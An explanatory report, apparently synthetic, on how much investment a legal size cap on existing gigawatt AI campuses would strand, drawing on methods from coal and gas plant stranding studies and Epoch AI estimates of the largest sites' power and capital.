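# Sunk Investment and Stranded-Asset Risk in Capping Existing Gigawatt AI Campuses

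## Gigawatt AI campuses, size caps, and what makes capital sunk or stranded

An AI campus is a building or group of neighbouring buildings, under one owner or operator, that houses computers specialised for artificial intelligence. Companies use these campuses to train AI models and run them for customers. The largest now draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the average demand of the city of Seattle, and each costs tens of billions of dollars.

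Some people who fear catastrophe from advanced AI want governments to restrict the computing power behind it. Others object to the effects of AI sites on local electricity bills and water supplies. Either group might ask for a facility cap, a legal limit on the size of any one AI site. If a cap applied to existing campuses, the owners of those over the limit would have to switch off, move or sell some of their equipment before it had paid for itself. The size of that loss would depend on what is on the site and how the law measures size, and estimating it requires a few economic distinctions that are easy to confuse.

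### What stands on a campus

The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts buildings as one site if they are near each other (within ten kilometres, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. A law would need its own definition of a site, since two halves of a campus a few kilometres apart might count as one large site or two smaller ones.

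Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is a good example of a gigawatt AI campus. The developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site has two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of a gigawatt, which lower the voltage of electricity from the grid, and a gas-fired power plant beside the second building. Campuses usually also keep diesel generators for outages.

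The power goes to eight large buildings full of racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt is enough for about 8,000 racks at 120 kilowatts each. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which flows through pipes to cooling equipment outside. At Abilene, rows of air-cooled chillers (large refrigeration units with fans on top) do this cooling and make the site easy to recognise from orbit.

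A campus's power capacity can be measured as IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment (servers, network and storage). Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is typically 20 to 50% higher. For Abilene's first two buildings, Epoch AI lists 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. At that ratio, the whole campus's 824 megawatts of IT power would correspond to about 1,150 megawatts of facility power. A one-gigawatt cap would therefore apply to Abilene only if the cap were defined by facility power. Both figures measure capacity, and Epoch AI puts a site's average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity.

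### What a size cap would limit

A legislature could write a facility cap in at least three units: electrical power, number of chips, or processing speed. Abilene has about 824 megawatts of IT power and a little over a million H100-equivalents, and it can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and is used to compare sites with different hardware.

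The unit used for a cap affects which sites it covers. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, more than Abilene, but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents) because its chips do less computation per watt. A cap of 900 megawatts would cover New Carlisle but not Abilene, while a cap of 900,000 H100-equivalents would do the reverse.

A cap could be set in power, number of chips or processing speed, and each has a drawback. Power is the easiest to check from outside, through permits and cooling equipment, but each new generation of chips does more computation per megawatt, so a fixed power cap becomes looser as a limit on computing. A plain count of chips treats old and new models alike. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's third and fourth buildings hold 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each of which does the work of about two and a half H100s. A cap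 on processing speed would account for such differences, but a chip's rated speed depends on the arithmetic, so a law would have to state which operations it counted. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out that Nvidia's data sheets normally assume a shortcut called sparsity, which doubles the rating. Epoch AI leaves sparsity out and counts 8-bit operations. On that basis, a gigawatt of Abilene's equipment would perform about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, whereas *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives about 10²² for a gigawatt site.

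All three limits apply to a site, whereas the better-known proposals limit the total computation used to train one model. The unit for that total is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish FLOP, the number of calculations in a training run, from FLOP per second, the speed at which a chip or cluster of chips can perform them. At its full rated speed, Abilene would perform 10²⁷ operations, one proposed ceiling, in under six days. A campus a tenth of the size would take about two months. A size cap alone therefore slows a large training run without forbidding it, and a company might also split the run among several sites that each complied.

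A training limit allows the whole campus to keep operating. The owner may not train a model beyond the ceiling but can still use every chip to run existing models for customers. The equipment may be worth less under such a rule if much of its value lay in training.

Few proposals strictly cap the size of a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight schemes for international agreements on AI. Four name a figure, and all four prohibit training above some total amount of computation. Only two of them also prohibit computing above some speed, and even that may not limit the size of a site. One of the two, Anthony Aguirre's in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, limits the rate of computation behind a model's outputs, so a campus that ran many separate models, each below the limit, would seem to comply at any size. *An International Agreement to Prevent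 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities but sets no maximum for a monitored site.

No facility cap of any of these kinds is in force. The nearest equivalent in American law is a pause on construction. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium, which suspends environmental permits for up to a year for projects of 50 megawatts or more (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). The lawyers Kosek and Lee (2026) write in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the order covers expansions as well as new sites. But Quartz (2026) reported that projects that already hold all their permits may go ahead, so for an operating campus the order restricts only expansion.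 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to pause construction nationwide, but Congress has not passed it.

Some campaigners against superintelligence think a ban on new data centres is aimed at the wrong target. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that such a ban leaves companies with their existing data centres, which can run stronger and stronger models as algorithms improve. A cap on existing sites would answer part of that objection by restricting capital that a construction pause does not affect.

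### Sunk, salvaged and stranded

Sunk cost is money already spent that no decision can now recover. Salvage value is what an asset would be worth if its owner sold it or put it to the best other use the law permits. Stranded value is the value an asset loses because a rule ends or limits its use early. It equals the asset's value without the rule minus its value under the rule.

Suppose a workshop paid $100 for a machine. The machine is now half worn out, and the work left in it is worth $50. A buyer with another lawful use for it would pay $20. The government then bans what the workshop uses the machine for.

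The workshop has not lost $100. Half of the machine's value went into goods that the workshop has already made and sold, and that $50 would be gone whether or not the ban had passed. Nor has it lost the whole of the remaining $50, because it can sell the machine and keep $20. The loss from the ban is the rest:

stranded value = $50 − $20 = $30

The sunk cost is larger. A sale would recover only $20 of the original $100, so $80 was already sunk before anyone proposed a ban.

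Salvage value must be measured under the rule, which may itself lower it. If the ban covered every workshop in the country, they would all be selling at once, and the $20 might fall to $5, raising the stranded value to $45. If a rule restricts an asset without banning it, as a cap on a campus would, the value under the rule also includes whatever the owner can still earn from the permitted part.

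People arguing about the cost of a cap can confuse the money spent, the value remaining and the future profit forgone. For the machine, the money spent is $100 and the value remaining is $50. The profit forgone is what the workshop would have earned from it, perhaps $75 over several years after wages and electricity. The $50 is what a buyer would pay today for that $75, which would arrive later and might not arrive at all, so adding the two counts the same earnings twice. The workshop may also have planned to buy a second machine. The ban means the owner loses the expected profit from that one too, but this strands no capital, because the money has not been spent and can go elsewhere.

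The remaining value also depends on the market. If demand for the workshop's goods collapsed before the ban, and the work left in the machine was worth only $25, the ban would strand $5. The other $25 would be a loss from the slump. An estimate for AI campuses also has to separate losses caused by a cap from losses caused by the market, which is harder because nobody knows what computing capacity will sell for in three years.

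The three quantities differ at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that bringing the campus into operation takes $31.2 billion in capital, about two thirds of it for computing equipment. Epoch AI notes that the owner may not have paid this yet, since loans may run for many years. The remaining value is lower and varies across the site, because the first building has been operating since September 2025 and the last two only since about November 2026. Estimates of future profit would have to come from Oracle's and OpenAI's forecasts.

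### Why sunk cost still matters

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on what it changes from now on. Banning the machine, at a cost of $30, is worthwhile if it would prevent $40 of harm but not if it would prevent only $25, whether the workshop first paid $100 or $1,000 for the machine. Keeping a campus running because it cost $31 billion would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

Stranded value belongs in the comparison because the rule causes that loss, but the owner's loss can overstate the loss to society. If customers of a capped campus moved to smaller sites with spare capacity, the owners of those sites would earn part of what the campus owner lost.

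Abilene's first two buildings needed $7.8 billion of capital, but Epoch AI estimates that they cost about $186 million a year to operate, including electricity, taxes and staff. Once the buildings exist, the owner does better to run them than to leave them idle as long as they bring in more than their operating cost, even if the original investment turns out to have been poor. A cap would therefore usually fall on sites that were still earning money.

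Past spending also determines who a cap would hurt. The company that bought the chips, the developer that put up the buildings and the lenders behind both have spent money they cannot recover, while a firm that has only drawn up plans can build somewhere else. The first group would probably fight a cap hardest, but the reaction to New York's order suggests that resistance starts before a rule reaches operating sites. The order affected no operating site, yet the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) that the industry's real worry was "the precedent". Some proposed AI agreements try to preserve some value for existing owners. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep operating under monitoring, which they present as a balance between political viability and effectiveness.

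Past spending matters most to a legislator in deciding when a cap should take effect. Equipment wears out and goes out of date, so a cap that binds later strands less of what is already installed. In three years the workshop's machine might have $20 of work left in it and sell for $8, so a ban then would strand $12 instead of $30. But unless the law also restrains new building during the grace period, owners can install new equipment that the cap would then strand. In March 2026 the operating part of Abilene represented $7.8 billion of capital, with more already spent on unfinished buildings, and by November it represented $31.2 billion.

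## How stranded capital is measured for coal and gas plants

Most methods for estimating stranded value come from research on coal and gas power plants. Many of these plants would have to close years early for governments to meet their climate targets, so researchers have worked out which plants would close, who owns them and how much value the owners would lose.

Economists, accountants, regulators and investors each had their own term for the loss. In 2013 Ben Caldecott of Oxford University and colleagues proposed a definition to cover them all, under which a stranded asset is one that has suffered "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities". A write-down is a cut in an asset's value in a company's accounts. An asset becomes a liability when owning it costs more than it brings in, as with a closed mine that still needs cleaning up.

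This definition is broader than a facility cap needs, because it also covers market losses, such as those from a fall in the price of coal. The word "unanticipated" matters because someone who buys a plant cheaply when a ban is expected loses little when the ban arrives, since the seller has already borne the loss.

### Finding the plants that would have to close

The usual starting point is committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it normally for the rest of its usual life. For a single power plant:

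committed emissions = capacity × hours in a year × utilisation × emissions per megawatt-hour × years of life left

If a 500-megawatt coal plant runs at 53% utilisation (its actual output as a share of its maximum) and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 2.1 million tonnes a year. If the plant is 15 years old and lasts 40 years, its committed emissions over the remaining 25 years are about 52 million tonnes.

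Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, estimated committed emissions from the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings as of 2018. For electricity, they used a database of individual generating units and assumed a 40-year life. They spread the retirement of units already older than that over the next five years to avoid a sudden artificial drop in emissions.

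The total came to 658 billion tonnes. The remaining carbon budget, the amount the world could still emit with a 50 to 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, was 420 to 580 billion tonnes. Existing equipment alone would therefore exceed the budget, and the power plants then proposed would add 188 billion tonnes. To stay within the budget, owners would have to close some equipment early, run it less or capture its emissions, unless someone removed carbon dioxide from the air.

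The estimate of committed emissions depends heavily on how long equipment lasts and how much it runs. Committed emissions would be only about 200 billion tonnes if power plants and factories lasted 20 years and ran at 20% utilisation, but almost 1,500 billion tonnes if they lasted 60 years and ran at 80%. Age also determines where the losses would fall. The average coal plant was about 11 years old in China and almost 40 in the United States, so Chinese owners would have lost far more of their plants' working lives if every coal plant had closed at once.

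A carbon budget limits total emissions but doesn't determine which plants close. One way to choose is to compare the emissions from each type of equipment with its value. Tong and colleagues estimated that power plants and industrial equipment accounted for more than 75% of committed emissions but less than 25% of the total value, about $5 trillion out of $22 trillion. Transport accounted for roughly two thirds of the value and less than 10% of the emissions. Closing a power plant early therefore avoids far more emissions per dollar lost than scrapping cars does.

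Fossil-fuel assets also differ from one another in similar ways. Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans (2026), in *Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters*, used data on individual firms and plants and found a "dirty tail" of assets with very high emissions for their value. In their economic model, the best policy closes these assets first and halves emissions within ten years. The main constraint on faster cuts is how quickly clean energy can expand, and the cost of stranding old plants matters less.

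That result holds even though they made closure fairly expensive. They assumed that a closed plant has no salvage value, since demolition and land restoration often use up the scrap proceeds. They also added a cost for compensation claims, legal delays and displaced workers. This cost rises with the square of the amount closed each year, so closing twice as much in one year quadruples it.

### Two ways to value a plant closed early

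Once researchers know which plants would close, they can value the loss by the capital not yet recovered or by the earnings the owner gives up. Unrecovered capital is the simpler calculation:

unrecovered capital = original cost × (years of life left ÷ normal life)

The formula assumes that a plant uses up an equal share of its cost each year. The alternative is to add up what the plant would have earned after paying for fuel, staff and upkeep:

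lost earnings = sum over the remaining years of [net revenue in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*]

Here *t* is the number of years from now, and *r* is the discount rate, the annual percentage by which future money is worth less than money today. In both cases the analyst subtracts any salvage value.

Suppose the 500-megawatt plant cost $1 billion and closes at the end of year 15, with no salvage value. It has 25 of its 40 years left, so its unrecovered capital is $1 billion × 25/40, or $625 million.

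To measure lost earnings, suppose the plant would have earned $75 million a year after running costs, just enough to repay the $1 billion over 40 years with a 7% return. If it closes with 25 years left, the lost earnings, discounted at 7%, are worth $874 million under these assumptions.

| Method | Assumptions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered capital | equal use of capital each year | $625 million |
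| Lost earnings | $75 million a year, discounted at 7% | $874 million |
| Lost earnings | $75 million a year, discounted at 10% | $681 million |
| Lost earnings | $40 million a year, discounted at 7% | $466 million |

The gap between $625 million and $874 million comes from interest. When an owner repays a plant's cost in equal annual amounts, the early payments are mostly interest, as with a mortgage. After 15 years, the owner has repaid only $126 million of the original $1 billion, compared with $375 million under the simpler formula.

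In the last row, the price of electricity falls by about $15 per megawatt-hour, which would cut the plant's net revenue from $75 million to roughly $40 million a year and the earnings lost by closing it to $466 million. If the price fell so far that the plant could not cover its running costs, the owner would lose no earnings by closing it. The simpler formula, which counts unrecovered capital, would give $625 million in both cases.

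Lost earnings are therefore closer to stranded value as defined earlier, but estimating them requires forecasting decades of prices and costs. Calculating unrecovered capital requires only a plant's cost, age and normal life, which researchers can find or estimate for thousands of plants. Tong and colleagues valued equipment in much the same way, but never let an item's value fall below 5% of its original cost.

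### Estimates for the world's plants

Published totals are hard to compare because they use different formulas. *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets* describes a study based on unrecovered capital. The study compares the capacity of the world's fossil-fuel power plants with what an International Energy Agency scenario for 2 °C would allow in each region, then counts the construction costs that owners of the surplus plants would not recover. Global Trade Review's *Pursuing warming target could strand US$500bn in power sector assets* puts the total at about $500 billion by 2050, of which governments' existing pledges would account for $212 billion.

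Johnson, Krey and colleagues (2015), in *Stranded on a low-carbon planet*, examined how the loss depends on timing. They used a model of the world's energy system to run seven scenarios that all aimed to limit warming to 2 °C but allowed different levels of emissions in 2030. In the scenarios with weak early policy, they first modeled power plant construction up to 2030 assuming a loose long-term limit. They then kept those plants in the model and imposed the stricter limit, so companies in the model had built coal plants without expecting the rule that closed them.

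The loss from coal plants between 2011 and 2050 was $165 billion (in 2005 dollars) in the scenario with the strictest early policy and $550 billion in the one with the weakest. In the weakest case, the world would have to close the equivalent of almost three 500-megawatt plants ahead of schedule every month from 2031 to 2050. The loss fell mainly on North America, western Europe and the former Soviet Union under strict early policy, while under weak policy more than three quarters of it fell on the regions that include China and India.

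These headline totals are higher than a simple count of unrecovered capital because they include interest and are not discounted. Johnson and colleagues spread each plant's cost over 30 years at 5% interest, which makes the annual charge 6.5% of the original cost, and multiplied this charge by the years of lost use. For a $1 billion plant closed halfway through its life, the result is 15 × $65 million, or $975 million, nearly its full original cost. However, the totals leave out any profit that a plant could have earned after its 30-year financing period.

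Edwards, Cui and colleagues calculated in *Quantifying the regional stranded asset risks from new coal plants under 1.5 °C* (2022) that abandoning new coal plants could avoid a 24% increase in capacity (503 gigawatts) and a 55% increase in stranded value ($520 billion). Each new gigawatt would thus strand more than twice as much value as the average existing one, because new plants would close with more of their lives unused.

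*Southeast Asia faces high stranded asset risk from coal power investments* (Fazeli, Do and colleagues, 2025) has a similar result, with potential losses by 2060 of $85–106 billion for coal plants operating or under construction. Building the planned plants as well would raise the range to $100–123 billion and halve the lifetime of new plants.

Robert Fofrich Navarro and colleagues found that 25 owners hold more than $770 billion of the stranded-asset risk if the world limits warming to 1.5 °C, according to Tocco's *A $770 Billion Climate Cost Lands on just 25 Power Companies* (2026). That is more than the $500 billion estimated for all owners in the study above, which assumed a looser temperature limit.

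### Tracing a loss to its final owners

The company that runs a plant may bear only part of the loss, because the rest can fall on its shareholders, which may be funds that invest other people's money. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden et al., 2022) traces losses through these layers of ownership. It covers oil and gas extraction rather than power plants, but the method would work for any asset with known owners.

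One study used the lost-earnings approach for 43,439 oil and gas assets. It compared each asset's profits over 15 years under two forecasts of oil and gas demand. The first forecast represented what investors expected before they took new climate policies seriously. The second assumed that the European Union and East Asia would meet their net-zero emissions targets. Discounted at 6% a year, the lost profits totaled $1.4 trillion.

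They then assigned the same $1.4 trillion at four stages: the country where the field lies, the headquarters of the company that owns it, the corporations and funds that own that company, and finally governments and individuals. The share falling on members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 39% at the oil and gas fields, 52% at company headquarters, 57% among corporate owners, and about 56% among final owners. At the last stage, governments bore $484 billion and private individuals bore more than half of the total.

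Lenders could bear some of the loss. At 239 companies, the losses exceeded shareholders' equity (the value left after debts) by a total of $129 billion, which would make these companies technically insolvent.

A single loss can also appear in several sets of accounts. When an oil company's shares fall, a fund that holds them loses value, and a bank invested in the fund may too. Semieniuk and colleagues added up the losses at every financial institution along the chain and got a total of up to $681 billion. That total is useful for judging the danger to the financial system, but adding it to the original $1.4 trillion would count some losses twice.

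Lost profit also leaves out losses to people who aren't owners. The revenue that would have paid workers and suppliers was on average four times as large as the lost profits.

### Rules on new plants and rules on existing ones

A government can reduce emissions by making existing plants more expensive to run or by restricting what companies build next. *Instrument Choice and Stranded Assets in the Transition to Clean Capital* (Rozenberg, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2017) compares these approaches in a model with clean and polluting equipment and a limit on total emissions. Investment in the model is irreversible, so an owner cannot turn a coal plant back into money or into a wind farm.

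A carbon price applies to every plant as soon as it takes effect. Some existing plants are then no longer worth running, and their owners lose the plants' remaining value. Performance standards on new equipment don't apply to existing plants, and neither do feebates, which charge buyers of polluting equipment a fee and use the money for rebates on clean equipment. Under either policy, existing plants run until they wear out, so no capital is stranded.

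Letting old plants keep running raises the total cost, because they use up more of the permitted emissions and the rest of the economy has to make more expensive reductions to stay within the limit. A carbon price costs society the least overall, but the immediate cost falls on the owners of polluting plants, who have reason to resist it. A carbon price that starts low and rises gradually can avoid stranding plants, though their owners still lose income when it starts.

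Grandfathering, which exempts existing plants from a new rule, has a similar effect. Johnson and colleagues calculated that it would eliminate stranded coal capacity and add 20 to 50 billion tonnes of emissions over the century. If plants closed after 30 years, the probability of exceeding 2 °C would rise by about one percentage point or less in most scenarios. But an exemption without an end date gives owners a reason to keep old plants running. If the plants ran for 50 years, the extra emissions would be about 180 billion tonnes.

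The case for sparing old plants depends partly on how cheaply the most polluting ones can close. Campiglio and colleagues found that closing these plants early costs little, which favours rules that cover existing plants. However, in *Capital Adjustment Costs and Stranded Assets in an Optimal Energy Transition*, Burda, Goeth and Zessner-Spitzenberg (2025) stress that even if clean energy can replace dirty energy completely in the long run, the cost of rapid equipment changes limits how much it can replace at first.

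### How earlier estimates compared with real prices

Estimates of stranded value are easier to judge when owners later sell their plants or accept money to close them. The United States provided such a test in the 1990s, when many states opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities had built their plants when regulators set prices high enough to cover the cost. In a competitive market, some plants would earn less than that, and the utilities wanted customers to make up the difference. They called this shortfall stranded cost and defined it as a plant's book value (its original cost less recorded depreciation) minus its market value.

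Most of the plants had never been for sale, so analysts had to forecast electricity prices and work out what each plant would earn. The rating agency Moody's estimated in 1995 that utilities stood to lose about $135 billion. Other estimates were several times higher or lower, largely because they assumed different prices.

Several states then required or encouraged utilities to sell their plants. In 1997 New England Electric System agreed to sell its fossil-fuel and hydroelectric plants for about $1.6 billion, about $500 million above book value. By the utilities' own definition, these plants as a group had no stranded cost. Nuclear plants, which had cost much more to build, did far worse. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts sold in 1999 for $80 million, most of it for the fuel. An estimate for a whole company could therefore hide large gains on some plants and large losses on others. Sale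 prices were also an imperfect guide to value, since the buyer of the New England plants went bankrupt in 2003.

Germany's reverse auctions, held under a 2020 law, provided a more direct measure. Owners of coal plants named the payment they would accept to stop burning coal, and the government paid the winners. A bid shows how much the owner expects to lose by closing, although an owner who expects little competition may ask for more.

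The closest thing to an earlier official estimate was the legal ceiling on bids, which was €165,000 per megawatt in the first round. The average winning bid was €66,259 per megawatt, or 40% of the ceiling, according to Frontier Economics' *Modern coal plants are top of the list to be shut down*. The winners included three of the country's most modern units, mainly because a rule adjusted bids for carbon emissions.

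The unrecovered-capital formula would have given a much higher figure for a modern plant. A plant that cost €2 million per megawatt and had 25 of its 40 years left would have €1.25 million per megawatt unrecovered, almost 19 times the average winning bid and more than seven times the ceiling. Owners accepted much less partly because their plants were earning little. Losing bidders also faced closure later without compensation, so a bid covered only the earnings lost by closing sooner. Owners also kept their sites, which they could reuse.

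Electricity prices rose sharply in 2022, and coal plants became much more profitable. Because the law also lowered the ceiling on bids from round to round, owners could no longer bid enough to cover what they would lose by closing. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* attributes the low participation in later rounds to these ceilings and the fixed closing dates. In the last round, the government sought 542 megawatts and received bids for about 280. It accepted them all, at €45,000 to €85,000 per megawatt, Clean Energy Wire reported.

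Within two years, the earnings that owners would lose by closing their plants had changed enough to disrupt the auctions, while the plants' unrecovered capital had fallen only slightly with age. The programme was still cheap. Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen found that the auctions had cost about €700 million by early 2023, according to the Hertie School in Berlin, and concluded that auctions could be the cheapest way to phase out coal.

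An estimate that counts every announced plant overstates the capital at risk, because some of those plants will never be built. Two studies based on 2016 data put the committed emissions of proposed coal plants at about 150 and 210 billion tonnes. Using 2018 data, Tong and colleagues found only about 100 billion, because companies had cancelled many of the projects.

### What carries over to AI campuses

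Researchers can measure stranded capital at an AI campus in the same order, by listing the equipment and its age, finding the capacity above the limit, estimating its remaining value and tracing its owners. Finding the capacity above the limit is simpler in one respect, because a facility cap applies to each site separately, whereas a global carbon budget requires researchers to decide which plants would close.

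A cap would also leave most campuses partly open, and the methods in the coal studies can measure the capacity this strands. Johnson and colleagues define stranded capacity as the part of a plant that sits idle when the plant runs below its design level. By this definition, a campus that had to cut its power from 1,200 megawatts to 1,000 would have 200 megawatts stranded.

Under a power cap, the owner of an AI campus would probably switch off the least valuable equipment first. This would be older chips that do little computing per megawatt, the counterpart of the most polluting fossil-fuel assets. Multiplying the campus's average cost per megawatt by the megawatts removed would then overstate the loss. However, a new campus filled with one generation of chips would have little such equipment.

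The comparison is weakest on lifetimes. An analyst can treat a coal plant as a single asset that lasts about 40 years, but a campus combines chips that last about five years with buildings, cooling and power equipment that last twenty or more. If a third of the money was spent on the longer-lived part, that part would account for slightly more than half of the unrecovered capital after three years.

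This also changes the effect of rules on new equipment. A ban on new coal plants takes decades to phase out existing ones. A limit on newly installed chips would affect almost everything on a campus within about five years, as the owner replaces its chips. The limit would strand few chips but could leave a building designed for twenty years of use without enough chips to fill it.

AI campuses also differ from power plants in salvage value. Campiglio and colleagues could reasonably assume that a closed power plant is worth nothing, because moving one is rarely practical. The buildings and grid connections of an AI campus can't be moved either, but its chips can, and a cap on the size of each site would still allow smaller sites to use them.

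A facility cap may also raise prices. In the oil and gas study, owners lost money because falling demand lowered prices, but a cap would restrict the supply of computing while customers still wanted it. If smaller sites could not quickly make up the shortfall, the price of computing would rise and the equipment still running on a capped campus would earn more, offsetting part of the owner's loss.

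Finally, there is much less experience with AI campuses to draw on, because no gigawatt campus has yet worn out its first set of chips. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, could check their assumed 40-year life against coal units that had already retired, which had lasted 35.9 years on average.

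## Counting the capacity above a cap and what it cost to build

The cost of capacity above a facility cap depends on the size of each site, the cap, and the cost of building a gigawatt. With a cap of one gigawatt of IT power in late 2026, two sites exceed it by a combined 283 megawatts, which cost roughly $11 billion to build. Some other caps would affect more than ten times as much investment. These figures are original costs, before any allowance for age or resale.

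### The largest sites

On 30 November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest had 4.4 gigawatts, or 28% of the total. The table below also includes three sites that should be among the largest once complete.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power now (MW) | H100-equivalents now | Capital now | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned capital |
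|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | $47bn | 1,531 (2027) | $58.0bn |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | $39.3bn | 1,925 (2028) | $72.9bn |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | $31.2bn | complete | $31.2bn |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | $25.6bn | 1,022 (2028) | $38.7bn |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | $24.1bn | complete | $24.1bn |
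| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 446,000 | $14.0bn | 2,263 (2028) | $85.7bn |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 0 | $0 | 2,064 (2029) | $78.2bn |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 0 | 0 | $0 | 1,750 (2028) | $66.3bn |

The capital figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except the current figure for Colossus 2, which is Epoch AI's usual cost per gigawatt multiplied by the site's latest size.

Companies rarely publish a site's power capacity, so Epoch AI usually works it out from the cooling equipment or the chips:

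IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Colossus 2, the company's stock-market filing gave chip numbers and server power for each stage of construction. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the servers at about 830 megawatts in June, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 megawatts of IT power. New Carlisle has little outdoor cooling equipment to count, because Amazon cools the buildings directly with air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) relies instead on permits, satellite images of roofs and generators, and an executive's remark about the number of chips.

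According to Epoch AI, an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Such errors have a proportionally larger effect on the excess above a cap than on a site's total. If every estimate were 1.4 times too high, no site would exceed one gigawatt, but if every one were 1.4 times too low, three sites would exceed it by a combined 1,350 megawatts. Satellite estimates are good enough to show which sites a cap might affect, but a regulator enforcing one would need meter readings or audited declarations.

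The count can also change quickly. On 27 November, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 was still 946 megawatts, so only 37 megawatts would have been above a one-gigawatt cap, all at New Carlisle. Three days later, the estimate for Colossus 2 was 300 megawatts higher, and the total capacity above the cap was more than seven times as large.

Planned capacity is less certain than current capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projected that Hyperion would reach 1,632 megawatts on completion in 2028. Later the same month, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) raised that to 2,064 megawatts and moved completion to the end of 2029. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) reports that Microsoft replaced its original design for part of the Fairwater Wisconsin site with a nine-building plan.

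An older forecast gives some idea of how far schedules slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that five sites would probably pass one gigawatt of facility power during 2026. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene each did so about two to four months late, assuming Epoch AI's default ratios of facility power to IT power. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were still below one gigawatt at the end of November 2026.

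### Where one site ends

The table also depends on what counts as one site. Prometheus consists of weatherproof tents, conventional buildings and space in other companies' data centres, spread along the length of a business park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) counts them together because Meta owns the chips. A law that defined a site by who owned the buildings would split Prometheus, since the developers QTS and Vantage own some of the buildings.

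Abilene raises the opposite problem. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion there, and Microsoft has since partnered with the developer, Crusoe, for an adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A law that counted capacity by chip owner would leave Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power, while one that counted by developer would combine the two sites into one of around 1.7 gigawatts, assuming both figures measure IT power.

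Something similar could happen at Fairwater Atlanta, which QTS built for Microsoft. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) leaves them out because nobody outside the companies knows who will use them.

### Power limits

For each site, the excess is its capacity minus the cap, or zero if the site is below the cap. With a cap of one gigawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 is 246 megawatts over and New Carlisle is 37 megawatts over. The excess at Colossus 2 is about the size of the site's first cluster, which had 110,000 processors. The excess at New Carlisle is less than the average capacity of its 18 buildings, which is 58 megawatts.

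If the cap limited facility power instead, it would affect three sites and about three times as much equipment. Epoch AI assumes facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a site. On those assumptions, a gigawatt of facility power supports 833 megawatts of computing equipment at New Carlisle and 714 at Colossus 2 and Abilene. IT power above the cap would be 532 megawatts at Colossus 2, 204 at New Carlisle and 110 at Abilene, or about 845 in all.

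A lower cap would affect more sites and exclude more capacity at each. At 500 megawatts of IT power, the five largest sites would all exceed the cap, by a combined 1,919 megawatts. That is almost seven times the excess under a 1,000-megawatt cap.

The excess above a fixed cap will also grow as owners finish the construction they have started. If every site in the table stays on its projected schedule, the excess above one gigawatt of IT power will rise from 283 megawatts now to 568 at the end of 2027 and about 3,600 at the end of 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle and New Mexico would together account for about 2,900 megawatts of the increase in 2028.

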